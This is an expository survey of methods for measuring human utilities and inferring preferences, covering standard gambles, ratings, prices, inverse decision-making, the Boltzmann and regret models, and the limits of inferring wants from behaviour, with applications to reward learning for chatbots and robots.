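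Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, found signs that certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent methods produce different utility curves. They took published curves that two other researchers had pooled and sorted them by method. For outcomes below a person's target, 16 of the 17 curves from certainty-equivalent studies had a risk-seeking shape, compared with 2 of the 11 from probability-equivalent studies. Above the target, 13 of the 17 certainty-equivalent curves had a risk-averse shape, compared with 3 of the 11 others. The studies asked different people different questions, so the method may not have caused the whole difference.

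The later published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, reports that certainty-equivalent questions generally make people look more willing to take risks. Their answers also changed with the gamble's probabilities and amounts, the wording, and whether they were taking on a risk or getting rid of one. In *Bias in Utility Assessments*, the direction of the bias depended on the gamble's probability, and showing people an explicit starting number could change it.

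Hershey and Schoemaker's *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) used a cleverer test, which built a second question from each person's first answer. Suppose someone says that $40 for certain is as good as a 50 percent chance of $100, and is later asked what chance of $100 would be as good as $40. She should say 50 percent. If she says 60 percent, distorted probabilities can't explain the difference. Her first answer implies u($40) = w(0.5) · u($100) and her second implies u($40) = w(0.6) · u($100), but a rising weighting function w can't satisfy both.

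Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. They showed that random error can create bias, but not of the kind they observed. Their preferred explanation is that people asked for a probability treat the sure $40 as already theirs. Winning then means gaining $60, but losing means giving up $40. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so they demand a better chance of winning.

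### Cancelling the probabilities

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, designed the trade-off method, a set of questions in which the probabilities cancel out. In their main example, a person has one of two diseases, doesn't know which, and has to choose between two operations. The common operation would give her 5 more years of life if she has the first disease and 6 if she has the second. The new operation would give her 2 years with the first disease and Y years with the second. She is asked how large Y must be for the two operations to be equally good.

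Call her answer x₁, and let q be the weight she gives to having the second disease. Her indifference means that

q · u(x₁) + (1 − q) · u(2) = q · u(6) + (1 − q) · u(5),

which rearranges to

u(x₁) − u(6) = ((1 − q)/q) · (u(5) − u(2)).

In the next question, x₁ replaces the 6 years and participants give a new Y, called x₂. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so x₂ is as far above x₁ in utility as x₁ is above 6. We don't need to know q to conclude this, and q can be a distorted probability as long as the distortion stays the same from one question to the next. The participants were given only a vague idea of how likely each disease was.

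The average answers to four such questions were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Starting from 6, the steps are 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years long. Each step adds the same utility but takes more years than the last, so later years are worth less than earlier ones.

Wakker and Deneffe then asked 20 of the same people standard-gamble questions. If 6 years has utility 0 and a person's last trade-off answer has utility 1, her first three trade-off answers have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The average utilities from the standard gambles were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. In a similar experiment with money, the averages were 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79. Certainty-equivalent questions gave utilities much closer to the trade-off values, and for money the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

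The experiment can't prove that the trade-off answers are the true utilities, because there is no independent measure to check them against. The argument for them is mostly theoretical. They are correct if people maximize expected utility, and also under prospect theory if the outcomes are all gains or all losses and keep the same order within each gamble.

The method is harder for participants, though. Of the 54 people who started the life-years experiment, Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude 13, some because their answers made no sense and four because no number of years would satisfy them in the last question. Each answer is used in the next question, so an early mistake affects every later answer. The method also needs outcomes that can be finely adjusted, as years and money can. It is hard to see how anyone could adjust a chatbot's reply until it was better than a second reply by exactly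 as much as the second was better than a third.

### Correcting the answers

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) keep the same questions but correct the answers. Analysts usually use expected utility theory both to infer a person's utilities from her answers and to recommend a decision. The paper's argument is that the theory can be right about how she should decide even if it is wrong about how she answers questions about gambles. An analyst can therefore use prospect theory to infer her utilities and expected utility theory to recommend a decision.

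For the standard gamble, the correction assumes that people treat the sure outcome as their reference point. If its utility is u, winning is a gain of 1 − u and losing is a loss of u. Let λ be the extra weight that people give to losses, and let w⁺ and w⁻ be the weighting functions for gains and losses. At the point of indifference, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) · (1 − u) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · u,

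and so

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The table below uses these values to convert three answers into utilities, first with each bias alone and then with both.

| Stated probability | Taken at face value | Distorted probabilities only | Loss aversion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
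| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The corrections are large, so it matters which one is right. In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the full correction removed the disagreement between certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent answers. Oliver got a different result when he tested whether corrections made people's answers more consistent with each other. Suppose a person gives one health state a utility of 0.9 and a worse one a utility of 0.5, with death as the bad outcome both times. If the worse state then replaces death in the gamble for the better one, she should ask for an 80 percent chance of success, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In earlier studies, people often asked for more. Oliver gave 30 people questions of this kind about length of life and tried five ways of correcting their answers. Only the correction for loss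 aversion alone made the answers more consistent than no correction.

The 2005 study by Bleichrodt and colleagues suggests that the sure option causes much of this. They had 65 economics students value two health states in five different ways, with at least a week between sessions. Prospect theory fitted the answers best overall, but its advantage came from the three methods that compare a gamble with a sure outcome. In the two methods that compare one gamble with another, they found no violations of expected utility. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, likewise found that expected utility theory worked well away from certainty and failed near it for about 40 percent of their subjects. However, they strongly rejected prospect theory's weighting function as an explanation, so it is risky to correct everyone's answers with a formula that sets γ to 0.61.

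A simpler remedy is to leave out the sure option, as McCord and de Neufville proposed in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). In the 2005 study's version, one gamble gives a 35 percent chance of living in the health state being valued, and the other gives a chance r of full health. Both otherwise end in death. If someone is indifferent between the gambles, then 0.35 × u = r, where u is the utility of the health state. Someone who is indifferent when r is 28 percent therefore gives the health state a utility of 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.8. This method still assumes that people take probabilities at face value, but neither option feels like something the person already has.

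As another safeguard, Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking answers against each other during the interview and asking the person to resolve any contradictions. That makes sense for a patient facing one serious decision, but it would be very expensive for thousands of training labels.

### Ratings

A rating avoids probabilities altogether. The analyst asks the person to place each option on a scale, for example with 0 for the worst, 100 for the best and 50 for something halfway between. To learn from the answers, one can fit a score by least squares, which means choosing the score c that minimizes the average squared distance from the ratings y₁, ..., y_n. Setting the derivative to zero gives

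d/dc (1/n) Σ (y_i − c)² = −(2/n) Σ (y_i − c) = 0,

so c = (1/n) Σ y_i, the mean rating.

Suppose a network is trained to score replies to prompts by minimizing the squared distance between its scores and people's ratings. With enough data and flexibility, its score for each reply converges to the average rating people would give that reply. (Minimizing the absolute distance would give the median instead.) The average is taken over everything that makes ratings of the same reply differ, so if it measures utility at all, it measures expected utility over the hidden context.

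A mean rating is a mean utility when each rating has the form

y = a + b · u + e,

with the same a and the same positive b for every answer, and an error e that averages to zero for every option. The mean rating is then a + b times the mean utility, which is as much as a cardinal scale requires.

Under the formula, ratings rise linearly with utility, but Wakker and Deneffe see no reason why they should. The theory allows ratings to be any increasing function of utility. Suppose they follow its square root, so an outcome with utility 0.5 gets 71 points out of 100. One chatbot always gives replies with a utility of 0.5. A second gives perfect replies 60 percent of the time and worthless ones otherwise. The second has the higher expected utility, at 0.6, but its average rating is 60 points, while the first chatbot's is 71. The average ratings therefore rank the chatbots in the wrong order, even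 though the individual ratings rank the replies correctly.

The ends of the scale cause a similar problem. An annotator who is careless about a five-star reply can only rate it too low, so her errors don't average to zero. Average ratings therefore end up too low for excellent replies and too high for terrible ones, which shrinks the measured differences at both ends.

People also use scales differently, so a and b vary between annotators. Suppose one annotator gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 stars, and another gives the same replies 4, 4.5 and 5. The usual fix is to normalise the ratings by subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by her standard deviation, which turns both sets into −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This works well if the annotators differ only in how they use the stars. If one of them happened to get better replies, subtracting her mean removes the difference in quality as well as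 the difference in generosity. Assigning replies at random largely prevents that. But if the second annotator really cared half as much about the differences between replies, dividing by her standard deviation hides this, and random assignment doesn't help.

In Wakker and Deneffe's money experiment, students named much larger sums than finance researchers did. After Wakker and Deneffe normalised each person's answers to run from 0 to 1, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This means that their utility curves had a similar shape, not that a given sum mattered equally to both groups.

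An annotator's scale can also drift as she works. Drift mostly adds noise if she sees replies in random order, but it biases the comparison between two models if she rates all of one model's replies in the morning and all of the other's in the afternoon. Repeating a few replies throughout the day would reveal the drift. There is some evidence that people can keep to a scale when they think carefully about a few serious options. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people judged air pollution policies by their cost and by the illness and deaths that would remain, and their direct assessments were quite stable over two weeks. Someone rating hundreds of chatbot replies a day may not be as steady.

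### Prices

Money has a unit that everyone already knows, so a price needs no invented scale. Suppose a person would pay at most m dollars to get reply A instead of reply B. If her utility is the value of the reply plus k times the money she has left, then paying m leaves her exactly as well off as taking B for free:

v(A) − k · m = v(B), and so m = (v(A) − v(B)) / k.

Her price is therefore the difference in value between the replies, measured in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators gave answers of this kind.

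The calculation assumes that k is constant, meaning that an extra dollar is always worth the same. This is a reasonable approximation for one person and small sums, but not for large sums. In their money experiment, Wakker and Deneffe asked students about hypothetical investments in units of 1,000 Dutch guilders, then worth about $570. On average, the first step up in the students' utility took about 207 units, or $118,000, and the fourth step, equal in utility, took about 311 units, or $177,000.

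The value of k can differ a lot between people, even for small sums. Suppose a better reply is worth 10 units of utility to each of two people, and a dollar is worth 1 unit to the poorer person and 0.1 to the richer. The poorer person will pay up to $10 and the richer up to $100. Averaging these amounts would give the richer person's preferences ten times the weight of the poorer person's.

Prices in surveys are also usually hypothetical, and people tend to name higher sums when they know they won't have to pay. Economists call this hypothetical bias. It would be harmless if everyone doubled every price, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, but it distorts the estimates when people exaggerate more about some subjects than others. An annotator might inflate the price they would pay to avoid medical misinformation, in order to sound noble, but give a realistic price for avoiding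 a clumsy sentence. The estimated difference in utility would then be too large for the misinformation relative to the clumsy sentence.

One way to discourage this is to make the payment real. The experimenter draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the one she named. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she has no reason to name a price other than what the reply is worth to her. Even with real payment, however, people sometimes put a higher price on one option and then choose the other.

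### Asking only what the decision needs

Measuring utilities with gambles is slow. The prenatal testing model that Chajewska and colleagues used has 108 possible outcomes, of which more than 70 can realistically happen, and a conventional interview needs a series of questions about each. They argue that making a good recommendation for the patient doesn't require knowing all these utilities exactly, because most of the missing detail wouldn't change the recommendation.

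Their method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions a new patient might have, which they estimated from those of earlier patients. The computer finds the decision with the highest expected utility under this prior. It then picks a standard gamble question, such as whether the patient would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best one. If the patient says yes, the guaranteed outcome's utility is above 0.6. The computer updates the distribution, finds the best decision again, and repeats the process until the expected loss from stopping is below a chosen limit.

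It picks a question by calculating how much the answer would improve the decision on average. Suppose a patient can choose between treatment, with a known expected utility of 0.6, and no treatment, with an unknown utility u. Before any questions, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5, so treatment looks better.

Suppose the computer asks whether u is above 0.6. There is a 40 percent chance that it is, in which case u averages 0.8 and the patient should refuse treatment. Otherwise she should accept treatment. Her expected utility after answering is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. Asking whether u is above 0.5 would be worth slightly less, 0.075. Asking whether u is above 0.2 would be worth nothing, because treatment is better if she says no, and if she says yes, the average of u rises only to 0.6, which ties with treatment.

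In this example, the best dividing line is the point where the two decisions are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question about any outcome always has its dividing line at a point where two decisions tie. The computer therefore only has to check a limited number of questions instead of every possible probability.

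They tested the method on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, using four fifths of them to estimate the prior and treating the rest as new patients. With a loose stopping rule, the method needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss from its recommendations was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter rule needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. The worst single loss was 0.28 under the loose rule and 0.087 under the strict one. The questions were also easier than usual, because the probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the patient's point of indifference, so she wouldn't have to make the fine distinctions that people get wrong.

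These results come from stored utility functions, and the method treats every answer as correct. A real patient who misunderstood the first question could lead it to a wrong result. The method also inherits any bias in the gambles, because a patient who distorts probabilities will give distorted answers however well the computer chooses its questions. It looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer would be useful only in combination with another.

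The prior is another weak point, since 51 women may not represent the next patient well. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, also choose standard gamble questions one at a time but use no prior. They consider every utility function that fits the answers so far and recommend the decision whose worst possible loss is smallest. They choose each new question to try to reduce that loss. The method protects an unusual patient better than an average over earlier patients would, but it ignores which utility functions are common, so it may ask questions that only rule out ones hardly anybody has.

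## The case for modelling how people decide

When Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker corrected the standard gamble for distorted probabilities and loss aversion, a stated probability of 0.70 became a utility of 0.42. The correction changed only the analyst's theory of how the patient had arrived at her answer, not the answer itself. On one view, all feedback, whether a choice, a rating or a price, is evidence about what someone wants only when combined with an account of how people turn wants into answers.

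The methods described so far already contain assumptions about how people decide. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people make independent errors of the same size about every option, and a mean rating measures mean utility only if ratings rise linearly with utility. Proponents of modelling how people decide want to state such assumptions openly, make them as realistic as they can, and then use them to infer utilities from behaviour.

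### Working backwards from behaviour

This approach is called inverse decision-making. The analyst first writes down a model of the decider, which gives the probability of each action for every utility function u that the person might have. The analyst then observes an action and applies Bayes' rule:

P(u | action) ∝ P(action | u) · P(u).

A utility function becomes more plausible if it made the observed action likely, and less plausible if it made the action surprising.

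*The Child as Econometrician* applies this rule to experiments in which children saw a character called Squirrel pick the same kind of toy, such as a red circle, five times. If there were only red circles to pick from, we learn nothing about his preferences from his choices. Suppose instead that half of the toys were blue flowers. If Squirrel had no preference, he would pick five circles in a row about 3 percent of the time (1 time in 32). If he liked circles and picked one 90 percent of the time, he would pick five in a row 59 percent of the time. The five picks therefore multiply the odds that he likes circles by about 19. Preschool children use evidence of this kind, according to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*.

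The usual model of the decider is Boltzmann rationality. If a person chooses from a set of options C, the probability that she chooses c is

P(c | C) = exp(β · u(c)) / Σ exp(β · u(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If an option has an uncertain result, u(c) is its expected utility in the decision theorist's sense.

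Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the Boltzmann model. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The Boltzmann model is the most random pattern of choice that fits this fact, so using it adds the fewest further assumptions about her.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues argue that the same formula can interpret almost any feedback a person gives a robot. The analyst has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on the screen. In a demonstration, the options are all the ways the person could have performed the task.

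The options are less obvious when a person switches the robot off. If she had done nothing, the robot would have carried on with its plan. Switching it off makes it stay where it is. Her action is therefore a comparison between these two outcomes, and she prefers the one where the robot stays where it is.

The robot has to know how reliable the person is before it can tell what being switched off means. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 90 percent chance that its plan is 2 units better than stopping and a 10 percent chance that the plan is 4 units worse. If β is 1, the person would switch it off 98 percent of the time if the plan is harmful and 12 percent of the time if it is helpful. If she switches it off, the robot should raise the chance of harm from 10 percent to 48 percent. If β is 3, she would hardly ever switch it off when the plan is helpful, so the chance of harm should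 rise to 98 percent.

Other feedback can mislead a robot that takes it literally. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. People tend to reward and punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one, rather than as a low score. Even an untouched carpet beside a paved path is evidence of what people want, because they must have chosen to walk around it.

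If the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's utilities, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

A weakness of this approach is that the analyst often has to guess which options the person had. Someone who buys a black coffee because the café has run out of milk looks like someone who dislikes milk. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

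### How people read each other

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and psychologists have tested whether they do it by working backwards from a person's choices using a model of how that person decides. In *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) asked each participant to sort many observed decisions by how strongly they indicated a preference. Earlier studies had mostly collected one or two judgments from each child, too few to tell competing theories apart.

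The researchers compared the participants' orderings with the predictions of two groups of models. The first group, which included the multinomial logit model, used inverse decision-making. Economists use the multinomial logit model to infer consumers' preferences, and it has the same form as the Boltzmann model. The second group inferred preferences directly from features of a decision. For example, the more films a friend turned down to see a comedy, the more he must like comedies.

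The two approaches can disagree. If a cinema is showing only comedies, a friend who goes there turns down many films but reveals nothing about whether he prefers comedies to horror. A rule that only counts rejected films would miss this, whereas inverse decision-making takes account of what the other films were. The participants' judgments supported inverse decision-making. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* also reports that such models can closely match how observers infer other people's preferences, beliefs and habits.

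These experiments test how observers reason, so they can't establish that the people being observed choose as the model assumes. Observers may all share the same mistaken theory of how people choose.

### Learning from close calls

Inverse decision-making can also measure how much someone cares about different mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study this for yes-or-no decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, using a framework called inverse decision theory.

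One of their examples is a government deciding which travellers to quarantine during an outbreak of a dangerous disease. Let q be the probability that a traveller is infected. Only the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes matters, so we can scale them to add up to 1, with a cost of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed case. Quarantining the traveller has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c, and letting her go has an expected cost of q · (1 − c). An official who minimizes expected cost quarantines her when

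q · (1 − c) ≥ (1 − q) · c, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

If the official acts whenever the risk exceeds 0.2, then c is 0.2. The loss is 0.8 for a missed case and 0.2 for a false alarm, so the official treats a missed case as four times as bad. An official who waits until the risk is 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

This works like the standard gamble, except that the gambles come from ordinary cases, so nobody has to answer hypothetical questions. It relies on expected utility in the decision theorist's sense. It can measure a cardinal trade-off even if the official is perfectly consistent, whereas the Bradley-Terry model can't measure the size of a preference if the person always chooses the option she prefers.

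The decisions do have to be made under uncertainty, however. No official would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, whether the official's c is 0.2 or 0.8. If an official quarantines a traveller with a 25 percent risk and releases one with a 15 percent risk, the official's c must lie between 0.15 and 0.25, so a missed case is between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Decisions about travellers whose risk falls inside that range narrow it further.

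We can work out how many decisions are enough. Suppose we want an estimate of c within ε of the truth. It is enough to see one case with a risk less than ε above c and another with a risk less than ε below it. If p is the density of cases near c, each decision has at least a p · ε chance of landing in a given one of these two intervals. The chance that m decisions all miss it is at most (1 − pε)^m, which is less than e^(−pεm). There are two intervals, so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−pεm). To keep it below δ, we need

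m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p · ε).

If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and we need 185 decisions to learn c to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, we need 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

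Their method also allows for some systematic mistakes. An emergency doctor may decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate, ignoring the other test results. If the analyst knows which evidence the doctor uses, the same formula holds, with q now the risk given that evidence. If the analyst doesn't know, the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. Ignoring some of the evidence seems a more realistic account of a doctor's mistakes than the Boltzmann model, in which she sometimes, at random, sends home a patient who is obviously having a heart attack.

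The analyst still needs to know the true risks, and the doctor must minimize expected loss given the evidence she uses. If an official quarantines people once the risk reaches 20 percent because it feels like 30 percent, the official considers a missed case only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, but the method would wrongly give a ratio of 4.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

A model of how people decide also has to specify what they are comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people comparing two video clips favour the one with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead favour the clip with less regret, meaning its actions are closer to the best possible ones.

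When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the player can still collect from a given position. Suppose a van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its goal, and starts five moves away. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two moves away from it. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so a person who looks only at total reward has no preference. But V(start) is −5. The first clip ends three moves from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

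Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game. They taught people its rules and rewards, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, so it typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 57 percent, against 54 percent for total reward. The gap is small, and neither model predicted the answers well. But among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the route that left the van in a better position, which the total-reward model can't explain.

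The two models also differ in what we can learn from a person's comparisons. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Someone who compares clips by total reward, without error, will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss in both cases. Her comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, so they can't show whether she would want the gamble. Someone who judges decisions will prefer a clip of the gamble to a clip of the safe action when the prize is 11, even if the gamble in the clip was lost.

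Random errors could reveal the missing distances in this example, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, but they don't help with a second problem. If the van in the delivery game gained 1 point for every move instead of losing 1, its best behaviour would be to avoid the goal forever. The difference in total reward between two clips of the same length would stay the same, so people comparing clips by total reward would give the same answers. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best behaviour, while comparisons based on total reward may not.

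Both models learned near-optimal behaviour from large sets of human answers, and the regret model succeeded more often with small sets. However, it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible in tasks where they have little expertise.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

If people don't answer as the model assumes, researchers can also try to change how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried displaying each path's total reward or regret, teaching people to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question. In the wording experiment, they asked a control group which path it preferred. They asked a second group which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage answers based on total reward, and a third group which path reflected "better decision-making",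 to encourage answers based on regret.

The table shows what percentage of answers agreed with the intended rule in the control group and after each change.

| Change | Total reward: control | Total reward: changed | Regret: control | Regret: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Teaching it in a different game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
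| Rewording the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect but isn't practical, because a developer who knew the true rewards wouldn't need to ask. Teaching is practical, and it worked for both rules when people learned and answered in the same game. When they answered in a new game, teaching still worked for total reward but not for regret. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

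These experiments were small, with about 40 people in each of the displayed-numbers groups and only 9 or 10 in each of the others. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the first teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly for failing checks of attention and understanding. The results may therefore not hold for less careful annotators.

A closer fit between people's answers and the model did not always produce better reward functions. After people learned to judge by total reward, their answers fitted the total-reward model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than the control group's. This was probably because the clips included too few routes that ended early to show whether each move should earn or lose points. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such routes improved the results.

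Teaching annotators how to answer might also change what they say they want without anyone noticing. In the delivery game, the researchers assigned the rewards, so they could check whether people's answers reflected them, but nobody can make this check for an annotator's own values. The distinction between total reward and regret also largely disappears when annotators judge single replies rather than sequences of actions, as they do in most language model training.

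### Telling wants from errors

All of these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. It would be better to learn this from behaviour too, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine it.

We can describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour.

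A man who always drives to work by a slow road along a lake may want to arrive quickly but be bad at choosing routes, or he may like the lake and be choosing well. He might even want to arrive quickly and systematically do the opposite of what he wants. Watching him on more days wouldn't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer can already predict what he will do in every situation. For any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a way of turning a reward function into actions, that would produce exactly this behaviour. So without further assumptions, a machine that tries to serve him can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome.

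Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
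- She wants to do exactly what π does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what π does at each moment, and always fails.

A short program can build any of these explanations from a description of π. Any correct explanation has to produce π, so its description can't be much shorter than π's. The absurd explanations are therefore close to the minimum length, whereas a realistic account of someone's wants and biases has to include extra detail.

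Another problem remains even if we exclude these three. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and what the person wants leaves their behaviour unchanged. Reversing both adds only a few lines to the program, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish a realistic account from one that gets everything the person wants backwards.

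The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and choosing one because it gives the right answer would require already knowing the answer.

One reply is that people's biases may be a sensible use of limited thinking time. If so, we could look for the preferences under which their behaviour is the best they could manage. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. One version explains biases by the environment people evolved in. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption.

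We can learn what the driver wants by asking him only if we assume that people are usually sincere and know something about their own mistakes. He may say that he hates being late and keeps misjudging the traffic, but what he says is part of his behaviour, and the absurd explanations can account for it as well.

That is a reasonable assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. By normative, they mean assumptions about wants or planning that observation can't establish. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A modest set can be enough. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a doctor may ignore some of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest, and this lets them recover her trade-off without treating her as perfectly rational.

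### When the model is slightly wrong

Any realistic model of people will still contain errors, so it matters how much damage they do. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people. One of them sees only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward and misses a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the learner knew a person's bias, the bias sometimes made her preferences easier to infer.

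Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two results about smaller errors in the model of the person. They set aside the problem of absurd explanations by assuming that the right model would identify the right reward function. They measure the error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

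They first show that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the model of how people decide can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data, but not ones that are almost identical. This hardly changes her overall behaviour, but it changes the probability of every action the learner has seen. Real people are unlikely to behave like this.

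The second result rules out such cases by assuming that the log probability of each action is a curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. If c is the minimum amount of curvature, then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

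Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound.

The strength of this guarantee depends on c. For a Boltzmann chooser with two options and β = 1, the curvature is P · (1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the first option. If the utility gap is at most 1, then c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. A KL divergence of 0.001 then allows a typical error of 0.1 in the gap. If the gap may be as large as 5, the multiplier is about 300 and the same divergence allows an error of 0.55. The guarantee is weak when one option is almost always chosen, because very different gaps then produce almost the same behaviour.

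Hong and colleagues simulated several biases in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, and also tested a bias derived from real people's play. They found that small mistakes in the model did not cause large errors in either case, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates the curvature assumption.

The kind of error in a model of behaviour may matter more than its size. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) try to determine exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, including when a parameter of the model has the wrong value.

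Some parameters matter more than others. A wrong value of β only changes the unit of the inferred utilities, so the ranking of the options and the ratios between the gaps are still correct. A wrong assumption about patience can be much worse. Suppose a woman values anything a year away at 80 percent of its value to her today, and is indifferent between a dinner tonight and a concert in five years. When the concert happens, it will be worth about three times as much to her as the dinner. An analyst who assumes that she doesn't mind waiting will conclude that the two are worth the same, and would be as willing to give her the dinner as the concert if both were on the same evening.

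## The case that no single utility function exists to recover

All the methods so far try to recover a utility function, but some people doubt that we have one. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can represent her preferences. If her ranking depends on whether someone asks her to choose, rate or name a price, it's unclear which ranking a machine should learn.

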